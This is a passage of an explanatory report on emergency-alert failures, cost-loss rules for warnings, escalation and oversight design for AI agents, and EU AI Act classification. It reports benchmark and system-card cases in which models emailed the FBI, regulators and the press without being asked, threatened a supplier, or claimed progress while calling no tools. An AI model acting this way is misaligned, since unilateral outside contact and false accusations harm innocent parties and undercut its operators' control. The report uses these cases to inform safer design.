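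Nicole McGinnis of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, described the sequence of events to a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018). The night supervisor mentioned the drill to the day supervisor only minutes beforehand. The day supervisor thought the night shift would run it, so he was not in the room. The recording that started the drill contained the word "exercise" three times, but also the sentence "This is not a drill." The officer who had to issue the alert believed the attack was real.

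The agency let one person send the alert alone. McGinnis said a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, because only the officer who sent it had misunderstood. The agency later required two people for both tests and real missile alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018).

Two officers can make the same mistake, just as sensors can. If each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of mistaking a drill for a real attack, the chance that both do so is one in a million. If both rely on the same confusing recording, that chance could be much higher. The second officer should check a different source, such as the drill schedule or the military through a direct line.

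The phone companies could not have stopped the alert either, because they had no discretion to question an official message. They passed it on within seconds, as the system's designers intended.

The correction took much longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018) reports that officials received the alert on their own phones at 8:10, three minutes after it went out, and began to cancel it. Cancelling an alert stops further copies from going out but doesn't tell people who have already received it that it was false. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* found that the first official announcement on social media came 13 minutes after the alert, and the correction over the alert system came after 38 minutes. The checklist for the drill had no step for correcting a false alert. The FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards would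 have prevented both the alert and the delay.

### A correct order sent to the wrong people

On 9 January 2025, during several large wildfires, Los Angeles County staff prepared and released a correct evacuation warning for neighbourhoods near the Kenneth Fire, but the software sent it to the wrong people. The warning went to nearly ten million county residents and some people in neighbouring counties, according to the county's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025).

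*Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) traces the error to software from the company Genasys. The outline of the evacuation area never reached the national alert system, and Genasys believes a network disruption was the cause. Without an outline, the message went to the whole county, and the software didn't warn staff that the outline was missing. In its reply to Garcia, Los Angeles County (2025) wrote that staff had targeted the message correctly and had seen nothing obviously wrong on their screens until the public received it. Genasys could not reproduce the fault. Neither account mentions an AI model.

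A second officer would probably not have helped, because the screen would have shown both of them the correct area. An approval protects people only if it applies to the message the system will send. The software now warns users when an alert is about to go to the whole county. A stronger safeguard would be to read the area back from the national system and show how many people live there, because a few neighbourhoods would be hard to confuse with ten million people.

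Software could also refuse to send any alert that lacks an outline of the target area, but then nobody, including the people near the fire, would receive it. It would be safer to hold the message for a few seconds and make staff choose between re-entering the outline and alerting the whole county.

The county cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message about 20 minutes later. The original wording made the wait worse, because the alert didn't name the area clearly enough for people elsewhere to know they could ignore it. The county has since added the date and time to its templates. It also includes a link to a map, because each message can hold only 90 or 360 characters.

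Some phones kept receiving old alerts for days. In messages that ABC News obtained, officials reported that no alerts were active and that all their efforts to stop the repeats had failed. The county first said that phone masts were resending stored messages as their power returned. Garcia's report instead attributes the repeats to overloaded networks, a lack of unique message identifiers and alerts that stayed valid for long periods. If each alert carried a unique identifier, a phone could recognise and discard a copy.

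### Warnings that people sent late or not at all

Officials can also wait too long. When fire destroyed much of Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, on 8 August 2023, about 100 people died and the county never sounded its outdoor sirens. The head of its emergency agency, who was on another island that day, later argued that this was the right decision because residents associate the sirens with tsunamis and might have run uphill towards the fire. The county sent an evacuation alert to phones more than an hour after the fire had flared up again that afternoon, but by then many phones had no signal.

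His argument had some merit, since people can't tell from a siren alone what the danger is. But a county that expects people to misunderstand its sirens in a fire can teach them a different signal or add a spoken message, and it has to do so before the fire starts.

In Kerr County, Texas, a flash flood on the Guadalupe River killed more than 100 people in the early hours of 4 July 2025. The National Weather Service had sent a flood warning to phones at 1:14 a.m. At 4:22 a.m., a firefighter asked the county's dispatchers to alert residents through the local phone system, and a dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve it. Some residents received that alert about an hour later, and others not until mid-morning. The county's emergency coordinator told state legislators that he had been ill and asleep.

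This was an approval gate as defined in the first section, and it held up the alert because nobody was available to approve it. It guarded against an unnecessary alert during the hours when a missing one was far more dangerous. For floods at night, the county could, for example, have let a dispatcher send the alert alone once the weather service had issued a warning and a responder had reported high water. AI models played no reported part in either disaster.

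### When a warning is worth its cost

Forecasters compare the two kinds of error with the cost-loss rule. Let *C* be the cost of the protective action and *L* the loss that it would avoid if the event occurred. If officials warn, people pay *C* whether or not the event comes. If officials don't warn, people lose *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. Warning is therefore cheaper when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means:

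warn when *p* > *C*/*L*

This is the calculation behind the flood payments in the previous section, and it has the same form as the escalation threshold.

Suppose 2,000 people live in a valley below a river. Evacuating them costs $200 each in travel, lost work and temporary shelter, or $400,000. If a flood came, the evacuation would prevent deaths and injuries that the county values at $8 million. The threshold for warning is therefore 400,000/8,000,000, or 5 per cent. If forecasters put the chance of a flood at 10 per cent, the county should warn, because staying silent costs $800,000 on average, more than the evacuation. At 2 per cent, staying silent costs only $160,000 on average, so the county should not warn.

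Nine out of ten flood warnings issued at a 10 per cent chance of flooding will be false alarms, even though each was the right decision. A county that judged its officials by the percentage of their warnings that were false alarms would push them to wait until a flood was nearly certain, when the roads might already be under water.

If only 60 per cent of residents obey, the warning does less good, but the threshold stays the same. The cost of evacuating and the loss avoided both fall by 40 per cent, so their ratio doesn't change.

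The answer does change if a false alarm makes people less likely to obey the next warning. Let *F* be the later loss that each false alarm causes. Warning now costs *C* plus *F* multiplied by the chance of a false alarm, and the rule becomes:

warn when *p* > (*C* + *F*)/(*L* + *F*)

If a false alarm now would make one resident in 20 stay behind in the next flood, *F* is 5 per cent of $8 million, or $400,000. The threshold then rises from 5 to about 9.5 per cent. At a 7 per cent chance of a flood, the county should warn residents if false alarms do no lasting harm, but not if they do this much. Missed warnings may also damage trust, which would lower the threshold again.

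A single alert threshold suits some people better than others. Most people can get under a table in a few seconds with almost no disruption, so an earthquake alert is worth sending even when strong shaking is unlikely. A false alarm does more harm at a hospital that has to stop an operation. Two levels of alert help with this, as long as the system sends the right one. Alerts carry some risk even for healthy people, and Mousavi and colleagues note that they can cause panic and injuries.

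### Whether false alarms stop people from listening

The evidence on whether false alarms damage trust is mixed, and most of it comes from warnings about real hazards that turned out weaker than expected or struck elsewhere. Officials often assume that false alarms do damage trust. McGinnis told the Senate committee that they can, but she gave no measurements.

Surveys of Android users suggest that people tolerate alerts for earthquakes they don't feel. More than 1.5 million people responded, and Stogaitis reports that 79 per cent of those who received an alert and felt nothing still found it very helpful. Neowin adds that 84 per cent of respondents said they would trust the system more in future, and that only 0.1 per cent had turned the alerts off. People who answer a survey may like the alerts more than those who don't. Few respondents can have received many false alarms, because *Global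 earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that 85 per cent of people who received an alert felt shaking.

Most tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent.

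Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and reached a different conclusion. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether its residents took protective action. Residents also thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the real one. False alarms may have had little effect on behaviour because people didn't notice them.

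One study measured deaths in real tornadoes, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how well homes stand up to wind. The other surveyed people, whose answers may not match what they do in a tornado. Together, the studies make a large effect everywhere unlikely, but they don't rule out an effect that leads to deaths in some places. In the valley example, *F* could therefore be anywhere from zero to an amount big enough to matter.

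Neither study covers an alert about an earthquake or a missile that never existed. People may excuse a forecaster whose predicted tornado passed ten miles away more readily than a system that warned of one that didn't exist. After the Nevada alert, five members of Congress (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025) wrote to USGS that accurate and reliable alerts were essential for public confidence, and asked how the system checks odd readings before sending an alert. A fast and specific correction probably limits the damage, though we can't tell from these cases by how much.

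### Where AI models fit in

Language models are better suited to alerts that a person releases than to earthquake warnings, because the models work with words and the person has time to check their output. They could draft a message, translate it, or turn a commander's description of a fire into an area on a map.

Drafting is the easiest of these to supervise. An official can read 360 characters in well under a minute and check that the message names the place, the danger and the action to take. A model could also check an official's draft for these things, which might have caught the vague wording in Los Angeles. But the county's remedy, a better template, is reliable and doesn't require a model.

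Translated alerts are harder to check because the official who approves them may not read the other language. The US National Weather Service has used AI software from the company Lilt to translate forecasts and warnings, and it suspended the translations for several weeks in April 2025 when the contract lapsed. If a translation wrongly told people to stay instead of leave, an official who reads only English would approve it. Agencies can reduce this risk by having fluent speakers approve standard messages beforehand, so that only place names and times change for each alert.

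A model choosing where to send an alert could misread which neighbourhoods a commander meant. Los Angeles County already avoids most of this problem with named evacuation zones, which field crews and alerting staff see on the same map. Before it had them, staff drew each area by hand, which the county describes as subjective, slow and prone to errors. An agent could suggest zones, but the software should still show the official the area and the number of people in it before any alert goes out.

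Earthquake warning software has to act alone because nobody can answer in time, and engineers can test its formulas on thousands of recorded earthquakes. But a language model that decided whether to evacuate a town based on emergency calls and social media would have few past cases to learn from, and many of its sources might be repeating one rumour. It could still alert the official on duty on much weaker evidence than an alert to the town would require, since waking one person unnecessarily does far less harm than evacuating thousands.

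## Limits on authority, contacts, and what happens when nobody answers

An agent that can wake the official on duty also needs instructions for when the official doesn't answer. People have to decide beforehand how much the agent can do alone, whom it can contact, how long it should wait for an answer, and what it should do if none comes.

### Limits on size and rate

A guardrail is a fixed limit on what an agent can do, enforced outside the model. The simplest one caps the size of a single action. In the hospital group, the agent can send small orders straight to the supplier, but large ones go to the supply manager.

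An agent can accidentally get around a cap on order size by splitting a purchase. If it needs 7,000 bags and the cap is 1,000, it can place seven orders. The software therefore has to apply the cap to the total ordered of the same product across days and suppliers, and across agents if the group runs several. The spending cap that cut costs in the Beer Game also limited a total.

A rate limit reduces the harm from repeated mistakes. The agent that misread one email and prepared forty small orders would have lost the group $8,000. If the software paused it after ten orders in an hour, the loss would stop at $2,000. The limit has to be well above the order rate on a busy normal day, or it will stop the agent when the wards most need fluid.

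Limits can also tighten when conditions change. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, point to safety standards under which designers define the conditions a system should work in, detect when it has left them, and trigger a fallback. A fallback is what the system does when the agent, the operator or the link between them fails. If the group has only tested its agent in weeks when nurses used between 700 and 1,500 bags, the agent could lose its power to order alone when weekly use exceeds 1,500 or the stock records are more than a day old, but still give advice.

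### Why limits belong outside the model

A language model reads an instruction such as "never order more than 1,000 bags" as text, alongside the supplier's email and a ward's urgent request for more fluid. It will usually follow the instruction, but its answers vary between runs, and an email may contain a sentence that reads like a new instruction. If the ordering system itself rejects every order above 1,000 bags, the limit holds regardless of what the model has read.

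The French grid operator RTE is designing agents that run grid studies but do not control the live grid. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe a server that gives a language model a list of tools for using a grid simulator, such as one that checks whether the network would survive the loss of any single line. They argue that the list should depend on the user's role. An agent helping someone in grid operations would not have the tools that planners need to alter the network's structure. They also want a person to approve critical actions. Much of the design is still a proposal.

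A guardrail can be wrong too. If the cap is 1,000 bags but the supplier's form counts boxes of 20, the software will let through an order for 20,000 bags. The group should test each limit by trying to get past it, and the agent's account should not be able to change the limits.

### Gates, veto windows and time limits

An approval gate suits irreversible steps, such as postponing operations, and a veto window suits steps that are reversible until a known time, such as an order the supplier will cancel for free before five o'clock.

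Supply Chain Management Review's *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (2026) describes an approval gate at an unnamed consumer goods maker. Five days into the month, a monitoring agent detected that orders in one region were more than 5 per cent above plan. Other agents revised the forecast, predicted that a warehouse would run out within 14 days, and compared faster production with moving stock. They recommended transferring 1,000 units from another warehouse. Managers received a short message with the recommendation, its costs, the agents' confidence, and what would happen if nobody acted. Planners remained responsible for approving and carrying out the transfer.

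Fourteen days leaves plenty of time for an answer. In a tighter case, the group can calculate the limit:

latest useful answer = time when the harm begins − time needed to carry out the action

If a hospital has 12 hours of fluid left and a van needs three hours to load and drive there, an answer must come within nine hours. The cost comparison may set a shorter limit. In the earlier transfer example, asking was worthwhile only if an answer came within 5.95 hours, so the group might give the manager three hours and her deputy two.

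Each kind of escalation needs a named person and a named deputy, because everyone who shares an inbox can assume that a colleague will deal with a message. The deputy must have the power to decide and be reachable when the first person is not. In Kerr County, the dispatcher knew that a supervisor had to approve the flood alert, but knowing this wasn't enough to get the alert out. A button marked "I'm looking at this" also helps, because the software can wait if someone presses it and call the deputy if nobody does.

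A veto window, the time a manager has to cancel an agent's planned action, offers little protection if it runs from midnight to five in the morning, when the manager is probably asleep. It should start only when the manager's phone confirms that it has displayed the message. Otherwise, the agent would treat a broken phone connection as consent. If no phone confirms, the agent should wait, unless waiting is more dangerous than acting.

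### Choosing the default

Once the time limit expires, the agent can only act or hold. Let *c_m* be the loss if it holds back an action that would have been right. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *c_w* on average and holding costs *p* × *c_m*, so the rule becomes:

act by default when *p* > *c_w*/(*c_w* + *c_m*)

Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that a large fluid order is correct, and a wrong order would cost $1,000. If the group has ten days of stock and the manager will be back tomorrow, holding a correct order costs perhaps $50. The threshold is then 1,000/1,050, or about 95 per cent, and the agent should hold the order. If a hospital will run out tonight and would have to postpone $20,000 worth of operations, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent, and the agent should place the same order.

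For the flood in the valley, this rule gives the same 5 per cent threshold as the cost-loss rule. The county's system should therefore send the warning if the chance of a flood is 10 per cent and nobody answers.

If the agent acts by default when nobody answers, its mistakes go through unchecked. If a fault cut the link to the officials, nobody could stop a false warning. The county can reduce this danger by tying the default to physical evidence, such as a high river gauge reading together with an official weather warning, and never to a language model's reading of social media.

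An agent that gets no answer can also take a smaller first step. An alerting agent might tell residents to get ready to leave, which disrupts them less than telling them to go. The hospital agent might reserve fluid with a supplier or have a van loaded, and leave the final decision open for another hour.

### Messages to outsiders

An agent can't take back an email, and the recipient may not know that software wrote it or that the software had seen only some of the records. Permission to send messages outside the organisation should therefore be separate from permission to order or move goods.

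*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending-machine business to run. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and bought stock by emailing suppliers. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies. They ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most money on average, but its shortest run collapsed after about 18 simulated days.

The agent assumed its goods had arrived because the delivery date had come, but they were still on their way, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to an "executive team", and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it emailed the FBI's internet crime centre to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It could have solved the original problem by checking the stock again later in the day.

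The agent had also searched for someone to escalate to, and whenever it stopped using its tools, it received the same automatic message telling it to continue. A named contact who answered might have corrected the mistake before the agent tried to contact strangers, though the experiment didn't test this.

A list of permitted addresses would have blocked the email to the FBI, but not the threats that Claude 3.5 Haiku sent to a supplier in another run. It wrongly believed that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It threatened legal action every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50. Because the agent was supposed to email this supplier, the permission has to cover the kind of message as well as the address.

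These models are old, so their error rates may not hold for current models. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that the benchmark's second version lasts a simulated year and that another version has several agents competing.

Some models have also contacted authorities when the evidence they had did point to wrongdoing. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a report on tests before release, for its models Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. In one test, Opus 4 worked for a simulated drug company and found records of a plan to hide deaths and other serious harms in a clinical trial. Its instructions had told it to "act boldly in service of your values". Without asking the user, it emailed two US health authorities and copied in the financial regulator and a news organisation.

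The card says that Opus 4 often took very bold action when it had broad access, instructions of this kind and evidence of serious wrongdoing. A search of 414 test conversations found 58 in which Opus 4 took surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested, compared with 36 for Sonnet 4 and 45 for the older Sonnet 3.7. Not all of these actions involved contacting authorities, and the testers had set out to provoke trouble, so the figures don't show how often this would happen in ordinary work. Anthropic says on its website that Opus 4's whistleblowing has appeared only in tests with extensive tools and special instructions to take initiative. A hospital group that gave its agent an email account and told it to "do whatever patients need" would nearly recreate those conditions.

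Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a much newer model, reports no new concerning alignment properties. That general finding is reassuring, but it can't replace a test with the group's own instructions and email tools.

Anthropic says whistleblowing by a model may be appropriate in principle, but warns that it can misfire when the agent has incomplete or misleading information. The risk of false accusations is greater when fraud is rare. Suppose five of 10,000 purchases are fraudulent, and an agent detects 90 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest purchases. It would report about 104 cases, and about 100 of them would accuse innocent people.

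Still, an agent that can report only to the supply manager has nobody else to alert if she is the one stealing fluid. The group can give it a second contact inside the organisation, such as a compliance officer, who can check the records and decide whether to call the police. The agent can then email approved suppliers about orders and deliveries in fixed wording, while any other message waits as a draft.

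### When the alarm software stopped

Even a well-designed escalation can fail to reach the operator. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. The Register (2004) reported that the official investigation listed a silent failure of alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, among the direct causes. This was conventional control-room software, not an AI model.

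According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled on one alarm and processed no more. Measurements kept coming in, and neighbouring companies kept receiving accurate data from FirstEnergy. But FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself, so to its operators the failure looked the same as having no problems to report.

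When the main server failed at 14:41, the program moved, still stalled, to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The IT staff received an automatic page after each failure and worked on the problem without telling the operators. At 15:08 they restarted the main server. They believed they had fixed the problem because the diagnostics showed every process running, but they didn't check with the control room, and the alarms were still frozen.

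People outside FirstEnergy noticed the trouble first. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP phoned to say that a line between the two companies had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and didn't pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at the site and got much the same answer. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines hit overgrown trees and shut down. An operator told the IT staff "I think we've got something seriously sick" at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm.

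The regional coordinator, MISO, might have given an earlier warning. But an analyst there had turned off the automatic trigger for its network analysis while fixing a fault, forgotten to turn it back on, and gone to lunch. At 16:05 another major line disconnected under the extra load, and the blackout began to spread.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the electricity industry's reliability organisation, blamed the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, and rejected "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. The sequence of events supports that view, because the IT staff knew about the servers and AEP knew about the line, but nobody was responsible for combining that information.

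### Heartbeats, separate channels and drills

A heartbeat is a short message that a system sends at fixed intervals to show that it is working. If the messages stop, a separate program alerts someone. With one heartbeat a minute and an alert after three missed ones, FirstEnergy's operators could have learned of the failure by about 14:18.

This works only if the heartbeat depends on the job itself. After the restart at 15:08, a heartbeat from the server would have looked healthy. Similarly, a message count would have made OpenAI's o3-mini look active during its worst Vending-Bench run. The model wrote that it was moving on to the next day but failed to call the tool that would do so, and it called no tools correctly for about 1,300 messages.

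A better check covers the whole path from the data feed to the manager. Each morning, a program could put an invented shortage, clearly marked as a test, into the hospital agent's data and wait for the manager to acknowledge the agent's question on her phone. If she doesn't, either the data feed, the agent or the phone has failed, or she has missed the question, and the group can find the cause before a real shortage.

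The agent's routes to the manager should not share a weak point. If its emails and phone alerts both use the hospital's network, one fault stops both, so one of them should go over the mobile network. A second copy of the agent that reads the same corrupted stock file would not help, just as FirstEnergy's backup server did not. A call from a ward nurse is an independent channel that already exists. If the nurse reports empty shelves and the screen shows plenty of stock, the manager should send someone to check.

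FirstEnergy's operators had never practised on a simulator for an emergency like this one. The hospital group could run a drill by blocking the agent's messages for an afternoon when stocks are high and timing how long staff take to notice. Staff should also practise withdrawing a mistaken declaration, since Hawaii's checklist had no such step and the state took 38 minutes to correct its missile alert.

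### Actions too fast for people

Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the network. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before the line failed at 16:05 could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy had a load-shedding plan, but it could disconnect only a few areas remotely and had to send staff to switch off the others.

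When a large power station suddenly fails, nobody has time even to press a button. In North America the grid's current alternates 60 times a second. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and this frequency falls, at first by roughly:

fall per second = 60 × shortfall/(2 × *H*)

The shortfall is a share of the generating capacity still running, and *H*, measured in seconds, reflects how much energy the spinning machines store. With a shortfall of 10 per cent and an *H* of 5, the frequency falls by 0.6 cycles per second every second. A relay, a device that measures the current and operates a switch, might be set to act at 59.3 cycles per second, which the frequency would reach in about 1.2 seconds.

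People therefore make the decisions beforehand, and no AI model takes part in the split-second response. Engineers choose the frequency at which the relays act and how much demand each step removes, and they can test these settings in simulations. Somebody also has to decide which districts lose power and which sites, such as hospitals, keep it. These are value judgements, like the ones about fluid. Afterwards, operators decide when it is safe to restore power.

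The trigger has to respond to the specific danger. In Ohio, the problem was overloaded lines and low voltage, so relays that measured only frequency would probably have done nothing before the blackout started to spread. A more sensitive trigger would catch more emergencies but would also cut off people's power when the grid could have recovered without doing so.

### Testing before release

The hospital group can first run the agent in parallel, with real data but no power to act. The agent records what it would have ordered and asked, while the manager works as before. This shows how many questions the agent would send and where it disagrees with her. When they disagree, someone has to check later who was right, because the manager also makes mistakes. A parallel run can't show whether she would answer the questions in time.

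Quiet months have few emergencies, so the group should also replay old ones. It could give the agent the records from the weeks after Hurricane Helene one day at a time, including only the information staff had that day. The hurricane may be in a language model's training data, so testers should change the names and dates. They should also add faults, such as a stock file that stops updating, and check whether the agent detects them.

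After that, the agent's authority can grow in steps. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) give a good reason to extend it one type of task at a time. They tested grid-planning agents on six levels of difficulty and four sizes of network, with ten attempts at each combination. An agent built on an OpenAI model solved the two easiest levels every time on the two smaller networks. One built on a DeepSeek model solved the second level every time but the easier first level only half the time. Neither produced results on the four harder levels or the two larger networks.

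The DeepSeek agent's failures came partly from the software around it. The agent left out part of the electrical load, noticed the mistake and tried again, but the software treated the new calculation as the old one and returned the stored answer. RTE's plan for testing its own agents might catch such a fault early. Picault and Goubet intend to test first the tools without a model, then whole studies run by an agent, and finally how well the system suits its users.

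An agent that succeeds in ten out of ten attempts could still have a true success rate of only 74 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that its agent meets the 0.75 threshold for small orders, the hospital group needs 11 correct orders in a row. It needs 59 for the 0.95 threshold for large orders. These figures assume that the test orders are independent and resemble the real ones. A new version of the model should start again at an earlier step, since it may behave differently.

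### An escalation table for the hospital group

The group can put all these choices in one table, which the directors approve and ordinary software enforces. The numbers below are invented and follow the earlier examples. Only routine questions count against the agent's attention budget, so the agent can always call about a shortage.

| Action | What the agent can do alone | Who answers | Time limit | If nobody answers |
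|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reorder | Up to ten an hour, within a total of 8,000 bags in four weeks | Nobody (the evening report lists the orders) | None | The order goes out |
| Large order, or any order above a limit | Nothing | Supply manager, then her deputy | One working day, or sooner if a hospital would run out | Hold, but order a week's normal supply if a hospital would run out |
| Transfer between hospitals | Prepare the van | Supply manager, then her deputy | Three hours, then two | Send it if the giving hospital keeps two days of fluid, otherwise hold |
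| Emergency budget for a second supplier | Release it once, when the forecast passes an agreed level | Supply manager, then her deputy | Veto window of two hours | The money goes out |
| Declaring a shortage | Nothing | Supply manager, then the medical director on call | 30 minutes each | No declaration, and the agent keeps calling both |
| Message to an outsider | Send orders and delivery questions to approved suppliers in fixed wording | Supply manager, then her deputy | One working day | The draft stays unsent |
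| Suspected wrongdoing | Save the relevant records | Compliance officer, then the group's lawyer | One working day | No outside contact, and the agent asks again |
| Missing heartbeat | Nothing (a separate monitor blocks its orders) | IT engineer and supply manager, both at once | 15 minutes | The base-stock rule places routine orders |

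## Legal duties and responsibility for errors

The hospital group's escalation table lists a person for most decisions, but it doesn't settle who is legally responsible when a decision is wrong. In the European Union, much depends on whether the agent counts as high-risk. The United States relies mostly on contracts and older industry-specific rules.

### Which agents the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For the hospital agent, these would be the software company and the hospital group. Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III.

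Point 2 of the annex covers safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set dispatch priorities, and systems that triage emergency patients.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a test based on failure can cover software that seems unrelated to safety.

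An agent that orders intravenous fluid or divides it between hospitals is probably not covered, even though its failure could kill a patient. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, counts six kinds of infrastructure in point 2, and hospital supply is not among them. The same agent might be covered if it also ranked emergency patients for the remaining fluid, because point 5(d) includes triage.

Annex III doesn't mention public alerts either, so a model that decided whether to warn a whole region of a flood could fall outside the high-risk rules, though the rules would normally cover one that sorted the region's emergency calls.

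### Does an agent that balances a power grid count?

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Omnibus changed the definition two months later, so some of the draft's examples may need revision.

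In the draft examples, the European Commission treats software that forecasts electricity demand as not high-risk if other systems handle the core safety functions. It reaches the same conclusion about software that warns a control room of a likely outage, because the operator decides what to do and a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage. By contrast, it considers that software that adjusts traffic lights directly affects road safety.

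The Commission's conclusion is harder to accept for one grid example, software that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand at intervals such as every 15 minutes. The Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could mislead people, affect the grid's stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but still classifies the software as not high-risk because the link to any harm is indirect. A court might disagree under the new wording on failures.

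An agent that balances the grid by itself, by changing what generators produce or switching lines, is probably covered, since a wrong action could cut power to homes and hospitals. But an explanatory passage in the AI Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it without being necessary for it to function. The Commission's example of software that detects heavy objects on weak bridges fits this description, and the Commission compares the software to an emergency button. Balancing is part of how a grid functions, so on this reading the agent could fall outside the rules because the grid depends on it. That would be a strange result, and a grid company would be unwise to rely on that argument.

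| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that orders hospital supplies | Probably not | Hospital supply is not on the list |
| Software that forecasts electricity demand | No, under the draft examples | Other systems handle safety |
| Agent that switches power lines by itself | Probably | A failure could endanger people |
| Software that prioritises emergency calls | Normally yes | Point 5(d) names this use |
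| Model that decides whether to send a public flood alert | Apparently not | Public alerts are not on the list |

Under the draft examples, an operator's presence helps to take an advisory tool out of the high-risk class. Awkwardly, this also exempts the tool from the rules meant to ensure that the operator can oversee it. Yet the Swedish dispatchers followed their model's advice almost as often when its confidence was low as when it was high.

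### What human oversight means

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice problems, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where it is used.

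Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Its strictest rule, confirmation by two people, applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A grid agent that acts alone could in principle comply if an operator can follow what it does and stop it in time. Picault and Goubet cite the Act's oversight requirement when they propose that an expert approve an agent's plan for a grid study and each new round of actions. Their proposal is sensible, but it goes further than Article 14 requires.

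In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) describe four modes of oversight for AI in physical systems. They match these modes to infrastructure sectors by how complex and risky the task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be. They argue that such AI copes badly with cascading failures outside its training assumptions.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the provider. Under these rules, a deployer would find it hard to defend oversight that relies on an inbox nobody reads at night or a reviewer who can't refuse.

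Deployers must also tell people when a system on the list makes or assists decisions about them. Seattle's fire department used its call software for more than two years without telling callers, which these rules would prohibit in Europe. A public dispatch centre would also have to assess how such a system might affect people's rights before using it, including whether some groups might get worse service. The Act exempts infrastructure systems under point 2 from that assessment.

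Under Annex III, the provider of a dispatch or grid agent checks its own compliance before the agent goes into service. Among Annex III systems, third-party assessment currently applies only to biometric ones. An organisation that builds a call-sorting agent from a general chatbot may also become the agent's provider and take on a provider's larger set of duties. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help by sharing documents and known weaknesses, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

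### When the EU rules start

The main high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. The European Union's stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A provider that has put at least one unit of a system into service before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A public dispatch centre that installs an agent in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules apply.

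Makers of language-model agents often replace the underlying model, which can change how often the agent asks a person even if the screens and tools stay the same. It would be reasonable to treat this replacement as a significant change, but the Omnibus doesn't specifically address it.

### Binding rules and advice in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the AI Act. The binding rules apply to particular activities, and most apply whether or not an AI model is involved.

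After Hawaii's false missile alert, the FCC required broadcasters and cable companies to report a false emergency alert within 24 hours of discovering that they had sent one. Government agencies can also report false alerts, but this rule doesn't require them to. It would not have required Los Angeles County, or the company whose software misdirected the county's evacuation warning, to report anything. The rule also doesn't cover missed alerts.

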